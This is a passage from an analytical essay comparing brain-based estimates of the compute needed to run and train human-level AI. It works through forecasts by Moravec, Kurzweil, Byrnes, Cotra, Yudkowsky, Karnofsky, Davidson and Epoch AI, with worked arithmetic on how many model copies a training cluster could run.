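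This has done well as a forecast about hardware. Grace (2015) found that prices were still consistent with his extrapolation. By January 2023, people could buy a gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, that performed 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil, in *the law of accelerating returns*, an essay from 2001, counts connections between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

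He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010. He expected $1,000 of computing to reach it "around the year 2023", though elsewhere in the essay he predicts that personal computers will do so around 2020. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, halves the requirement to 10^16 but keeps the 2023 date, according to the *SingularityisNear Appendix*.

His 2001 figure is about 240 times the speed of the RTX 4090 (2 × 10^16 ÷ (8.3 × 10^13)). But he was counting a simple kind of calculation that he expected suitable hardware to do at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary computing, so it is hard to say how far off he was.

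Kurzweil argued that the exact brain figure hardly matters, because computing was improving so quickly that being wrong by a factor of 100 would move his date by only about six years. This is a good defence of an estimate of the compute needed to run AI, but estimates of the compute needed to train it vary far more. The lifetime and evolution anchors, at 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a difference of about 50 years at the same rate of improvement.

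### Why they expected software to follow

Neither man thought fast hardware would be enough. Kurzweil calls it "necessary but not sufficient", and in *The Singularity*, an interview published by Edge, he says the software is more controversial. His main answer is that researchers can copy the brain's design. They would scan it in ever finer detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, and turn the results into working models.

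Kurzweil expected this to produce a machine that could pass for a person in conversation by 2029, six years after the $1,000 hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the argument through his book. He says that brain scans are doubling in resolution every year and that models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never compares the pace of this work with that of hardware or expresses it in years. Even if the software is improving very fast, it could still be decades late.

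Moravec relied more on the history of AI. He says the typical AI researcher's computer stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because as computers became much cheaper, researchers bought more of them instead of faster ones. After 1990 the computers' speed doubled every year, and programs soon began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

He thought faster computers helped by letting learning replace some of programmers' work, as it had in programs that read printed text. At 10 million instructions per second, these programs relied on descriptions of letter shapes that programmers had written by hand. Above 100 million, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

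The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields like vision and speech, where everyone agreed that computing power was the limit. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in a program. Hanson also asked whether, if Moravec was right, it would be best to fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

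Moravec answered with a simple model in which a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer starts at 10^8 instructions per second and doubles in speed every year at the same price. Reaching 10^14 takes a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one computer each get human-level AI in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the rest brings this forward to year 19. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have fast enough machines in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

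Hanson pointed out that the model doesn't include the number of trials needed or the cost of each. Moravec thought the number was manageable because evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments". He doesn't explain how he got this number, and Cotra's estimate has a thousand times that many worms alive at any one moment.

### Did they leave out training?

Carlsmith's objection that Moravec and Kurzweil left out the computing needed for training is a fair criticism of the dates they predicted. It is a little unfair to their descriptions of the future, which did include training. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into every robot they sold. Kurzweil described spending years teaching one computer to recognise speech, using thousands of hours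 of recordings, after which anyone could download the result in seconds.

What they didn't do was estimate how much computation the training would take, or allow for it in their forecasts. Moravec's numbers let us try. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as a 10^14 robot brain performs 10^17 operations per second, and in a year it would perform

10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about three times the lifetime anchor, so if training takes roughly as much computation as a brain does during childhood, his factory could do it. If training takes the 10^31 FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, the same computer would need 10^14 seconds, or about three million years.

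### Byrnes's gaming computer

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* is about running cost, except for a short section at the end. Byrnes imagines that researchers have known for about three years how to build a machine that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and have spent that time making it efficient. In January 2023 he thought there was a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

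Byrnes cares about the answer partly because of regulation. A government could plausibly track every cluster with thousands of specialised chips. Gaming PCs would be much harder to track, and people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s. Expensive training wouldn't solve this problem. Byrnes expects the parameters of any trained system to leak sooner or later, and anyone who had them could run the system or train it a little further for a small part of the original cost.

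One objection is that the first human-level systems will probably be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest clusters. Byrnes replies that a start-up or a university group could discover a much better algorithm on modest hardware, and that even if the first systems are huge, we will still have to deal with the efficient ones that come later. His figure is therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, but he doesn't intend it for that purpose.

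To estimate the computing power, Byrnes takes Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons and lowers it at each step. Carlsmith allowed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Byrnes thinks 10^14 is much more likely, because the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that gives every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex have. He also thinks a typical synapse receives closer to 0.1 spikes per second than 1. His estimate is therefore 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, compared with Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^15.

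Carlsmith then allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, and Byrnes uses 1. He cites a model in which the branches of a neuron do little more than simple logic, such as firing if this input and that one are both active. The top of his range is therefore

10^14 × 1 = 10^14 FLOP/s,

roughly what the RTX 4090 can do. The evidence on single neurons is mixed, though. Beniaguev's seven-layer network points strongly the other way.

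Byrnes calls 10^14 "very conservative" because it still assumes that the computer imitates neurons, when a much simpler program might do the same job, as in his sine-wave example. Video game consoles show how large the difference can be. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3 gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, but less exact imitations had run well on 25 megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would be comfortable dividing his estimate by perhaps another 100 to account for this, though he says he offers no justification for that number.

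Chess is some evidence that thinking can take much less computation than the brain uses. Paul Christiano points out that a program with a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play far better than any person. Byrnes puts such a program at under 50 million parameters, compared with about a billion synapses in a honeybee. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

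Other forecasts are both higher and lower than Byrnes's. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 3,000 times his figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written argument for Yudkowsky's claim.

### Is arithmetic the limit, or memory?

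A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, stresses that memory speed has fallen far behind calculation speed. Graphics processors in 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the brain the ratio is close to 1 to 1, because a synapse both stores information and calculates with it.

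Memory matters a great deal if a machine has to store something for every synapse. Moravec allowed one byte each, or 10^14 bytes for the brain. The RTX 4090 can read 10^12 bytes a second, so it would take 100 seconds to read them all once. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so it wouldn't have to read them all every second, but even at Byrnes's lower rate of 0.1 spikes per second, it would have to read 10^13 bytes for each second of thought, ten times what it can. Storage is a bigger problem still, because holding 10^14 bytes would take about 6,000 cards with 16 gigabytes each, the memory Byrnes assumes. Cannell himself has argued that training a human-level system would take around 1,000 graphics processors, because of memory and not arithmetic.

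Byrnes answers that the brain contains far less information than it has synapses. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of thing a language model also knows, such as grammar, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. Judging by the size of language models, he thinks this would compress to about 10^10 bits, which makes 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, for the whole cortex. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with a similar amount:

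100 × 25 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 8 × 10^10 bits.

The card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, which he thinks is very likely enough for human-speed thought.

On this estimate the brain has about 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. The ratio could be that high because the brain may have to store the same information in many places. Each small patch of the visual cortex, for example, probably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge, while a computer can store the method once and use it everywhere. More generally, if the brain uses one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to do so.

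As Byrnes understood him, Cannell had two criticisms of this. First, the brain might store information loosely because compressing it would take more computation, in which case a machine that stored it compactly would need more than 10^14 FLOP/s. Second, it seems implausible that a language model knows 100 times as much as the language areas of a human brain, given that people are more capable.

Byrnes thinks people's advantage lies in working out how to do unfamiliar things, not in how much they know. He compares the brain with GPT-3 to see whether storing knowledge compactly takes extra computation. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a thought that occupies a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds uses 10^14 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He puts one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much, so GPT-3's compact storage doesn't seem to need extra computation. His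 figure for GPT-3 looks low. With 175 billion parameters, 2 FLOP for each and a factor of three to include the backward pass, the total is about 10^12 FLOP, or a third of the figure for the brain. The comparison also depends on one pass through GPT-3 being something like one human thought.

Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after hearing from Cannell. In June 2024 he also withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He now prefers to say that a brain stores no more than about 100 gigabytes. The card could read that much only ten times a second, and it wouldn't fit in 16 gigabytes of memory. He still kept his headline estimates.

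Models that people already run at home also provide some evidence. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes a study of language models small enough for a personal computer. They accurately answered 88.7% of single questions in chat and reasoning. In 2023, the best freely available models could match companies' own models on only about 23% of questions. Accuracy per watt had improved 5.3 times in two years, through better models and better chips. This fits Byrnes's expectation that running costs fall once people know how to build something, but answering single questions is much easier than doing science like von Neumann.

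### How many copies can run after training

Training a large model takes a large cluster of chips, and the developer can use the same chips to run the model once training ends. If we know how much computation one copy needs, we can work out how many copies those chips could run at once.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, sets out the calculation in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. It takes k × p FLOP to run a model with p parameters for one token. Under the Chinchilla rule the model trains on m × p data points, with m = 20, and if tasks have longer horizons each data point is h tokens long. With the usual factor of three for training,

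training FLOP = 3 × h × k × m × p^2.

A public spreadsheet, unsigned but with a note thanking Finnveden for his help, applies this to a training run of 10^29 FLOP, its author's best guess for the largest by 2035. It uses h = 3 and k = 1.5, so

3 × 3 × 1.5 × 20 × p^2 = 270 × p^2 = 10^29

p = √(10^29 ÷ 270) ≈ 1.9 × 10^13 parameters.

Running the model then takes 1.5 × 1.9 × 10^13 ≈ 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP per token, or 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at one token per second. If training lasts 10^7 seconds, about four months, the cluster must perform 10^29 ÷ 10^7 = 10^22 FLOP/s. After training it can run

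10^22 ÷ (2.9 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^8,

or about 350 million copies. One token per second is slower than speech, however. At ten tokens per second, the same cluster could run 35 million.

If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the usual brain figure, the number falls to 10^22 ÷ 10^15 = 10^7, or 10 million. But this assumes that developers could train such a model with 10^29 FLOP, and the formula says they couldn't. At one token per second, a model that runs on 10^15 FLOP/s has about 6.7 × 10^14 parameters, and training it would take

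270 × (6.7 × 10^14)^2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP,

about 1,200 times as much. A cluster that could do this in four months could run 12 billion copies. So a bigger model means more copies, not fewer, as long as the developer can afford to train it. This happens because doubling the parameters doubles the cost of running one copy but quadruples the cost of training, and therefore the size of the cluster.

The opposite happens if training takes little compute. If Byrnes is right that a machine can learn in about one human lifetime, training takes 10^24 FLOP at the usual brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. A cluster that does this in 10^7 seconds performs 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to run only 100 copies. Many more could still run on other people's computers: at Byrnes's own estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, the RTX 4090s that people had bought by January 2023 could run roughly 100,000, if they had enough memory.

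To estimate the number of copies, we therefore need both the brain figure and the size of the cluster, which we can measure or infer from an estimate of training compute.

Finnveden made a similar estimate from the hardware that existed when he wrote. He estimated that all the world's AI chips together provided about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and assumed that a quarter of that, 10^21 FLOP/s, would train a model for a year and then run it. Those chips would generate about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. He warns that many of the chips wouldn't have enough memory to run such a large model efficiently.

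Numbers like these have become common in writing about AI risk. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* examines a 2022 argument by Karnofsky that the servers used for training could run up to hundreds of millions of human-level AIs for a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. His millions of fast copies and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions may require similar amounts of computation, since one copy at 100 times human speed takes as much as 100 copies at human speed.

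After training ends, running copies of the model still uses chips that could do other work. In the spreadsheet's example, running all 350 million copies for a year would take about three times as much computation as the four months of training did. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that about 60% of an AI company's computing would go to serving customers, 30% to training the next model and 10% to experiments. Copies that do AI research would compete for chips with the experiments they are meant to plan. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the company would do better to run no copies and use the chips for experiments.

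### Spending more computation on each answer

So far we have treated each copy as needing a fixed amount of compute to run, like a brain. But developers can get better answers from a trained model by letting it compute for longer. Reasoning models do this by writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a system can also make many attempts and choose among them. The compute per token stays about the same, but the number of tokens depends on how hard the problem is and how good the answer has to be.

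In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, using 33 million tokens. With 5.7 billion tokens, about 170 times as many, it scored 87.5%. The extra computation roughly halved its error rate with no further training. If every task needed 170 times as many tokens, the cluster that ran 350 million copies could do only as much work as about 2 million copies did before.

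Ordinary programming tasks can also take millions of tokens. A commenter on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* reports that a leading system on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, and 11.8 million or more for the most demanding tenth. At one token per second, a copy would take 30 days to use 2.6 million tokens. If every fix took that many, the 350 million copies would finish about 130 fixes a second. That is a lot of programming, but much less than one would expect from 350 million programmers.

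With the spreadsheet's model, each of those fixes would take 2.6 × 10^6 × 2.9 × 10^13 ≈ 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 21 hours to perform that many. A programmer who fixed the fault in an afternoon would therefore have used less computation than the model, even though the model needs less than a thirtieth of the brain figure to run at one token per second. To compare how much computation a person and a machine use for a job, we need to know how long each takes as well as how many FLOP per second each uses.

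Finnveden had expected something like this. If training still takes as much data as it does now, the world will be able to run a huge number of copies of any model it can afford to train. Together, the copies could do more AI research than people do, even while each token is worth less than a second of a human researcher's thinking. The models would do much of this work by thinking for a long time, dividing up problems, or generating many solutions and picking the best.

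Developers can also reduce training compute by having models think for longer. Suppose that a model trained with a tenth of the compute does just as well if it uses ten times as much compute on each answer. A developer plans to use 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^25 FLOP for all the model's answers to customers, a total of 1.01 × 10^27. With the smaller training run, training and answers take 10^26 FLOP each, so the total falls to 2 × 10^26, about a fifth as much. A second tenfold cut would reduce training to 10^25 FLOP but raise the answers to 10^27, bringing the total back to 1.01 × 10^27. The total is lowest when training and answers use about the same amount of compute. Another commenter quotes an Epoch AI analysis that reached the same conclusion, that developers who can trade training for inference should use similar amounts of compute on each.

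The exchange rate in this example is an assumption. o3's scores aren't enough to calculate a real one, because they don't show how much extra training would have raised the score by the same amount. But the example does show the effect on the number of copies. The model trained with less computation needs a training cluster a tenth as large, and each answer takes ten times as much computation, so after training its cluster can produce only a hundredth as many answers per second as the larger one.

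## The view that the brain figure cannot be turned into a training cost

Cotra responded to Moravec and Kurzweil by adding the training compute that their dates left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this correction repeats their mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other uses, or in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky wrote the essay mostly as imaginary conversations with Moravec, an unnamed forecaster and Open Philanthropy, so he also wrote most of his opponents' replies.

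### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasting human-level AI from the brain's computation is like forecasting it from the brain's power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The forecast from watts looks absurd because we know that neurons use energy to pump ions back across their membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. We know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. Yudkowsky thinks that if we learned those details, the forecast from computation would look just as absurd.

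Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Moravec could graph only the available computing power, but Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge.

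Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict when the world will end, because we don't know the current minimum.

Yudkowsky replies to the charge that Moravec forgot training by saying that hardly anyone in 1988 thought of it as a separate step requiring enormous computation. Programmers wrote a chess program, ran it, and it played chess. Neural networks stopped working if they had more than a few layers. As late as 2007, the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings averaged the results of 107 models, because researchers had no standard way to get better answers by putting the same computation into one bigger model. The huge gap between the computation needed for training and for running came with a method that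 became dominant later. Someone who wanted to add a training figure to Moravec's estimate in 1988 would have had to guess that method, and knowing more about the retina wouldn't have helped.

He is also suspicious of the dates. An old rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt holds that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, and Cotra's median was about 2050. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, Scott Alexander (2022) finds the rule only roughly right, since Moravec and Kurzweil each looked 22 years ahead and Cotra 32. Such a pattern is a reason to check a forecast carefully, but it doesn't identify an error in it. Yudkowsky admits that he made a bad forecast himself in 1999, when as a teenager he called 2020 the most realistic date.

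### Between evolution and one brain

Yudkowsky believes that a good enough programmer could build a mind that runs on less computation than the brain figure. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so whatever a brain does in a moment of perception must take no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row, and a fast machine working in sequence can imitate many slow parts working side by side, while the reverse isn't generally possible. Transistors are also more exact than synapses, which are noisy. These are reasons to think that 10^15 FLOP/s is more than enough to run a mind, but they don't help predict when AI will arrive, because they assume that someone already knows how to build it.

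The compute needed to create such a system therefore falls as knowledge grows. For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale with evolution at the top and a single brain at the bottom. He puts evolution at 10^43 operations, from memory, compared with Cotra's 10^41. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer would have known so little that the quickest way to get a mind was to let programs evolve, at about that cost. Gradient descent, he says, has since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude:

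10^43 ÷ 10^10 = 10^33 FLOP,

which is close to the middle of Cotra's estimates. He expects later discoveries to push it further towards the bottom.

He describes the bottom as the compute needed to run one brain. That is a rate, so we need to multiply it by a length of time to compare it with the top. Alexander paraphrases him as placing training "somewhere between evolution and a human childhood", which suggests using the length of a childhood. A childhood comes to 10^24 FLOP, 19 orders of magnitude below 10^43, so on this reading gradient descent has covered ten of the 19 and nine remain.

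Yudkowsky wouldn't use this scale to predict a date. He calls both ends bad anchors, and offers the scale only so that people who use those anchors will notice which way the requirement is moving. For his own limit, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, far below the bottom of the scale.

### Can a halving time stand in for new ideas?

Cotra's forecast does allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms halve the training requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that AI developers will switch to different methods, and that a steady reduction in the old method's requirement can't represent this. At 2.5 years per halving, the requirement would have halved six times between 2006 and 2021, a 64-fold reduction (he says about 50). If that were the whole effect of better algorithms, researchers with about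 50 times the computing power could have matched the AI of 2021 using the techniques of 2006. He finds this absurd, since deep learning had not properly begun in 2006.

Alexander quotes a commenter who answers that every algorithm keeps improving with more compute over a certain range. A newer algorithm is only moderately better within the older one's range, but the older one stops improving beyond it.

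Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs is an example. To win the 1995 computer chess championship, someone with modern software could have spent about 50 times less on computing than the winner did, and someone with modern hardware over 1,000 times less. Better hardware therefore contributed more than better software to reaching the 1995 standard. But the old software can't reach the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware. Cotra's estimates are about a standard that no system had reached in 2020, so they depend on 2020 algorithms continuing to improve over many more orders of magnitude.

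Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Language models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, which counts against this part of his case, but developers have also changed the design and the training, so his exact prediction remains untested. According to Astral Codex Ten, no shift of the kind he expected had happened by 2026, though his expectation of AI well before 2050 has held up.

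### Karnofsky's reply: a bound, not a date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report, agrees with much of the criticism. He writes in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way her calculation assumes, by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. The calculation also treats computing power as the only obstacle, and leaves out the difficulty of finding suitable training data and the chance of a breakthrough. He contrasts it with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature.

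What he takes from the report is a sense of how surprised to be if transformative AI still hasn't arrived once developers can afford enormous amounts of computation:

| By | What Cotra projects developers could afford | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Training in some plausible scenarios | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | Training models ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks | 50% | 25% to 75% |
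| 2100 | As much computation as all animals in history | About 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

Karnofsky also answered the argument about watts, in a reply that Alexander quotes. He would be interested in power consumption too if AI got steadily better as it used more power, and if it had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thinks AI's abilities do track computation in roughly this way.

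Computation also differs from energy in that a general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure someone can write down, given enough time and memory. If a procedure that produces intelligence takes 10^41 FLOP, 10^41 FLOP are enough for anyone who can program it. By contrast, 20 watts in a chip won't do what 20 watts do in a brain. Yudkowsky's analogy is therefore a good argument against using a biological total as a best guess, but a much weaker one against using it as an upper bound.

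To serve as an upper bound, though, an estimate needs a procedure that developers could actually run. Cotra's six estimates differ a great deal in this respect:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | What must be true for this to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 before her adjustments | Developers have an algorithm that learns as well as a child's brain |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | Ordinary networks keep improving up to brain size, and feedback within minutes teaches them nearly everything |
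| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | Developers find a design with very few parameters, and gradient descent can train it |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Ordinary networks keep improving, and feedback within hours or days is enough |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | Ordinary networks keep improving, and developers can supply enough tasks that last about a year |
| Evolution | 10^41 | A simulated environment is good enough and cheap enough, and evolution on Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky |

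The long-horizon and evolution anchors are the best candidates for a bound because they assume the least cleverness. Cotra was about 80% and 90% confident in them respectively. PaLM has shown that the raw lifetime figure fails as a bound for the methods of its time. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter Alexander quotes, points out that the figure would hold if researchers always found nearly the best algorithm for the computing power they had. They would then match the brain by the time they had as much computation as it uses, or sooner if the brain's algorithm is poor. PaLM is evidence that researchers don't find such algorithms that quickly.

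### Does the reply work?

Yudkowsky anticipated this in his dialogue. Open Philanthropy's character asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the design can work at all. The character replies that if the design might fail, the true requirement could be higher than Cotra's estimate, so Yudkowsky can't also say that her estimate is predictably too high. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that Cotra's method gives very little information about when AI will arrive. The second, which rests on his own view of the field, is that her dates are too late. So his criticism of the method isn't by itself a reason to expect AI sooner.

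Karnofsky concedes the criticism as it applies to a best-guess date, but he does answer the stronger claim that the totals carry no information. Someone who gives transformative AI a 5% chance by 2100 has to explain what would stop developers who could afford to repeat evolution's computation and had 80 years to work on everything else. The cost of simulating the environment might be one explanation.

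An upper bound can't show that AI is far away, however, and Karnofsky's probability ranges have ceilings as well as floors. He finds it hard to sympathise with anyone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, partly because developers probably couldn't afford long-horizon training by then, if it turned out to be necessary. This treats the estimate as something AI might have to wait for, which is the use Yudkowsky objects to. Karnofsky's ceiling of 75% for 2060 comes from his feeling that transformative AI wasn't imminent, and has little to do with the brain estimate. According to Alexander, Cotra also called her result a central estimate rather than a bound, as a compromise between reasons to treat it as an upper bound and reasons to treat it as a lower one.

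### Davidson keeps Cotra's number

The best-known successor to Cotra's forecast hardly changes her training estimate. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He models how spending, better chips and better algorithms speed one another up, especially once AI does some of the research. The model still requires an estimate of the computation needed to train the final system, and his best guess is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, for a system that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s.

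Davidson's figure for running AI is the same as Cotra's, ten times the brain estimate. For his main simulations, he raises her whole probability distribution for training by a factor of ten, because doing all cognitive work is harder than being transformative. He also cuts the probability that training needs more computation than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The brain figure therefore affects his forecast about as much as it affects hers.

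Davidson also uses brains to estimate how much harder the last 80% of tasks will be. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post on the same work, he suggests that chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20% of the tasks. An AI model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, takes nine times the compute, so the gap could be as small as one order of magnitude. He settles on four orders of magnitude, partly because AI may be very good at some tasks long before it can do others.

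In that post Davidson calls the training requirement the "most subjective factor" in the framework he took from Cotra, and in the full report he ranks it as the most important input for the speed of the transition. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive work is 2043 with Cotra's distribution and 2034 with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP. The transition from 20% to 100% also shortens, from 2.9 years to 1.7.

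Davidson's numbers also imply a very large supply of AI workers. If training took 10^7 seconds, the cluster would perform 10^36 ÷ 10^7 = 10^29 FLOP/s, enough to run 10^29 ÷ 10^16 = 10^13 copies at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Davidson also gets about 10 trillion, and thinks developers could use that many copies to get the same work out of a model trained with 10 to 1,000 times less compute. Even his 10^36 FLOP therefore looks more like an upper limit than a requirement.

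### Replacing the brain with human writing

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, estimates training compute without using the brain. They imagine a judge who reads a text and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human writing, the more the judge has to read before deciding. They reason that if the judge still can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model can do the work of writing one.

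Scaling laws connect this to compute. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fits a formula for a language model's prediction error. Part of the error is permanent, because human writing is partly unpredictable, and the rest shrinks as parameters and data grow. The part that shrinks equals the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge. For Chinchilla, this is about 0.25 units per token. A judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs about 3 units of evidence (ln 20), or about 12 tokens (3 ÷ 0.25).

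Under the same formula, this part of the error shrinks in proportion to compute^0.154, so making the text ten times as long takes 10^(1/0.154) ≈ 10^6.5, or about three million, times as much compute. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. To hold out for 12,000 tokens, roughly a long scientific paper, a model would need

6 × 10^23 × (10^6.5)^3 ≈ 2 × 10^43 FLOP.

That is more than Cotra's estimate for evolution, but no real judge is perfect. If people need ten times as many tokens as a perfect judge, the requirement falls to about 6 × 10^36 FLOP, and if they need a hundred times as many, to about 2 × 10^30. Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for this, but there is little evidence about its size. Like horizon length in Cotra's model, it can change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

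The method also assumes that the formula holds far beyond the models used to fit it, and that a paper that looks right is as good as one that is right. The result is meant as an upper bound, since a model could be a useful scientist without imitating every habit of human prose. Yudkowsky's doubt about Cotra's bound applies here too, because the bound would fail if the training method stopped improving along the way.

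### Extrapolating what AI can already do

The AI Futures Project went further in its AI Futures Model of December 2025, which starts from measured abilities. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to a level at which AI could take over the programming in AI research, then models how much faster research would go. Growth in compute still helps drive the trend, but the forecasters don't need a compute total derived from biology to say where the trend must end.

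They instead need an estimate of the time horizon AI must reach. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's guess that AI would need to handle tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development, though the matching number on METR's scale might be quite different. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, after 13 months, and 4,000 hours, about two years of work, after 24 months. An eightfold error in the required horizon would therefore move the date by less than a year, as long as the trend continues.

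The new assumptions are that the trend continues and that success on METR's tasks carries over to real research. The AI Futures Model treats the judgement needed to choose experiments separately, using much less data. But people can check this sort of forecast every few months as new models come out. Yudkowsky had complained that anyone whose model could really produce a date like 2050 should also be able to predict some earlier event. Nobody can test a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP that way, because success with less compute would show only that the figure was too high, and failure at 10^30 FLOP would be consistent with it.

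## Whether a newborn brain is an untrained system

Forecasters who estimate training computation from biology have to choose between a lifetime of brain activity, at 10^24 FLOP, and the whole of evolution, at 10^41. The choice depends partly on what a baby inherits. A newborn brain might be like a short program with a good method of learning and almost no knowledge, in which case training an AI would correspond to growing up. Or it might be like a network that has already been through most of its training, with connections that natural selection has tuned over hundreds of millions of years. Childhood would then be only the last stage of training, and 10^24 FLOP would leave out most of the computation.

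Byrnes thinks a newborn brain is mostly like the short program, so he compares the genome to the code that engineers write. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts much more weight on what animals inherit. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he suggests that training artificial networks could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution". Such a network starts with random connections, so its training has to supply both what animals inherit and what they learn.

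### What fits in 750 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. There are four possible letters, so each one carries two bits, and the total is 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares the genome's capacity with the space that a list of the brain's connections would take. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, and the brain has about 10^14 synapses, so the list would take

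10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

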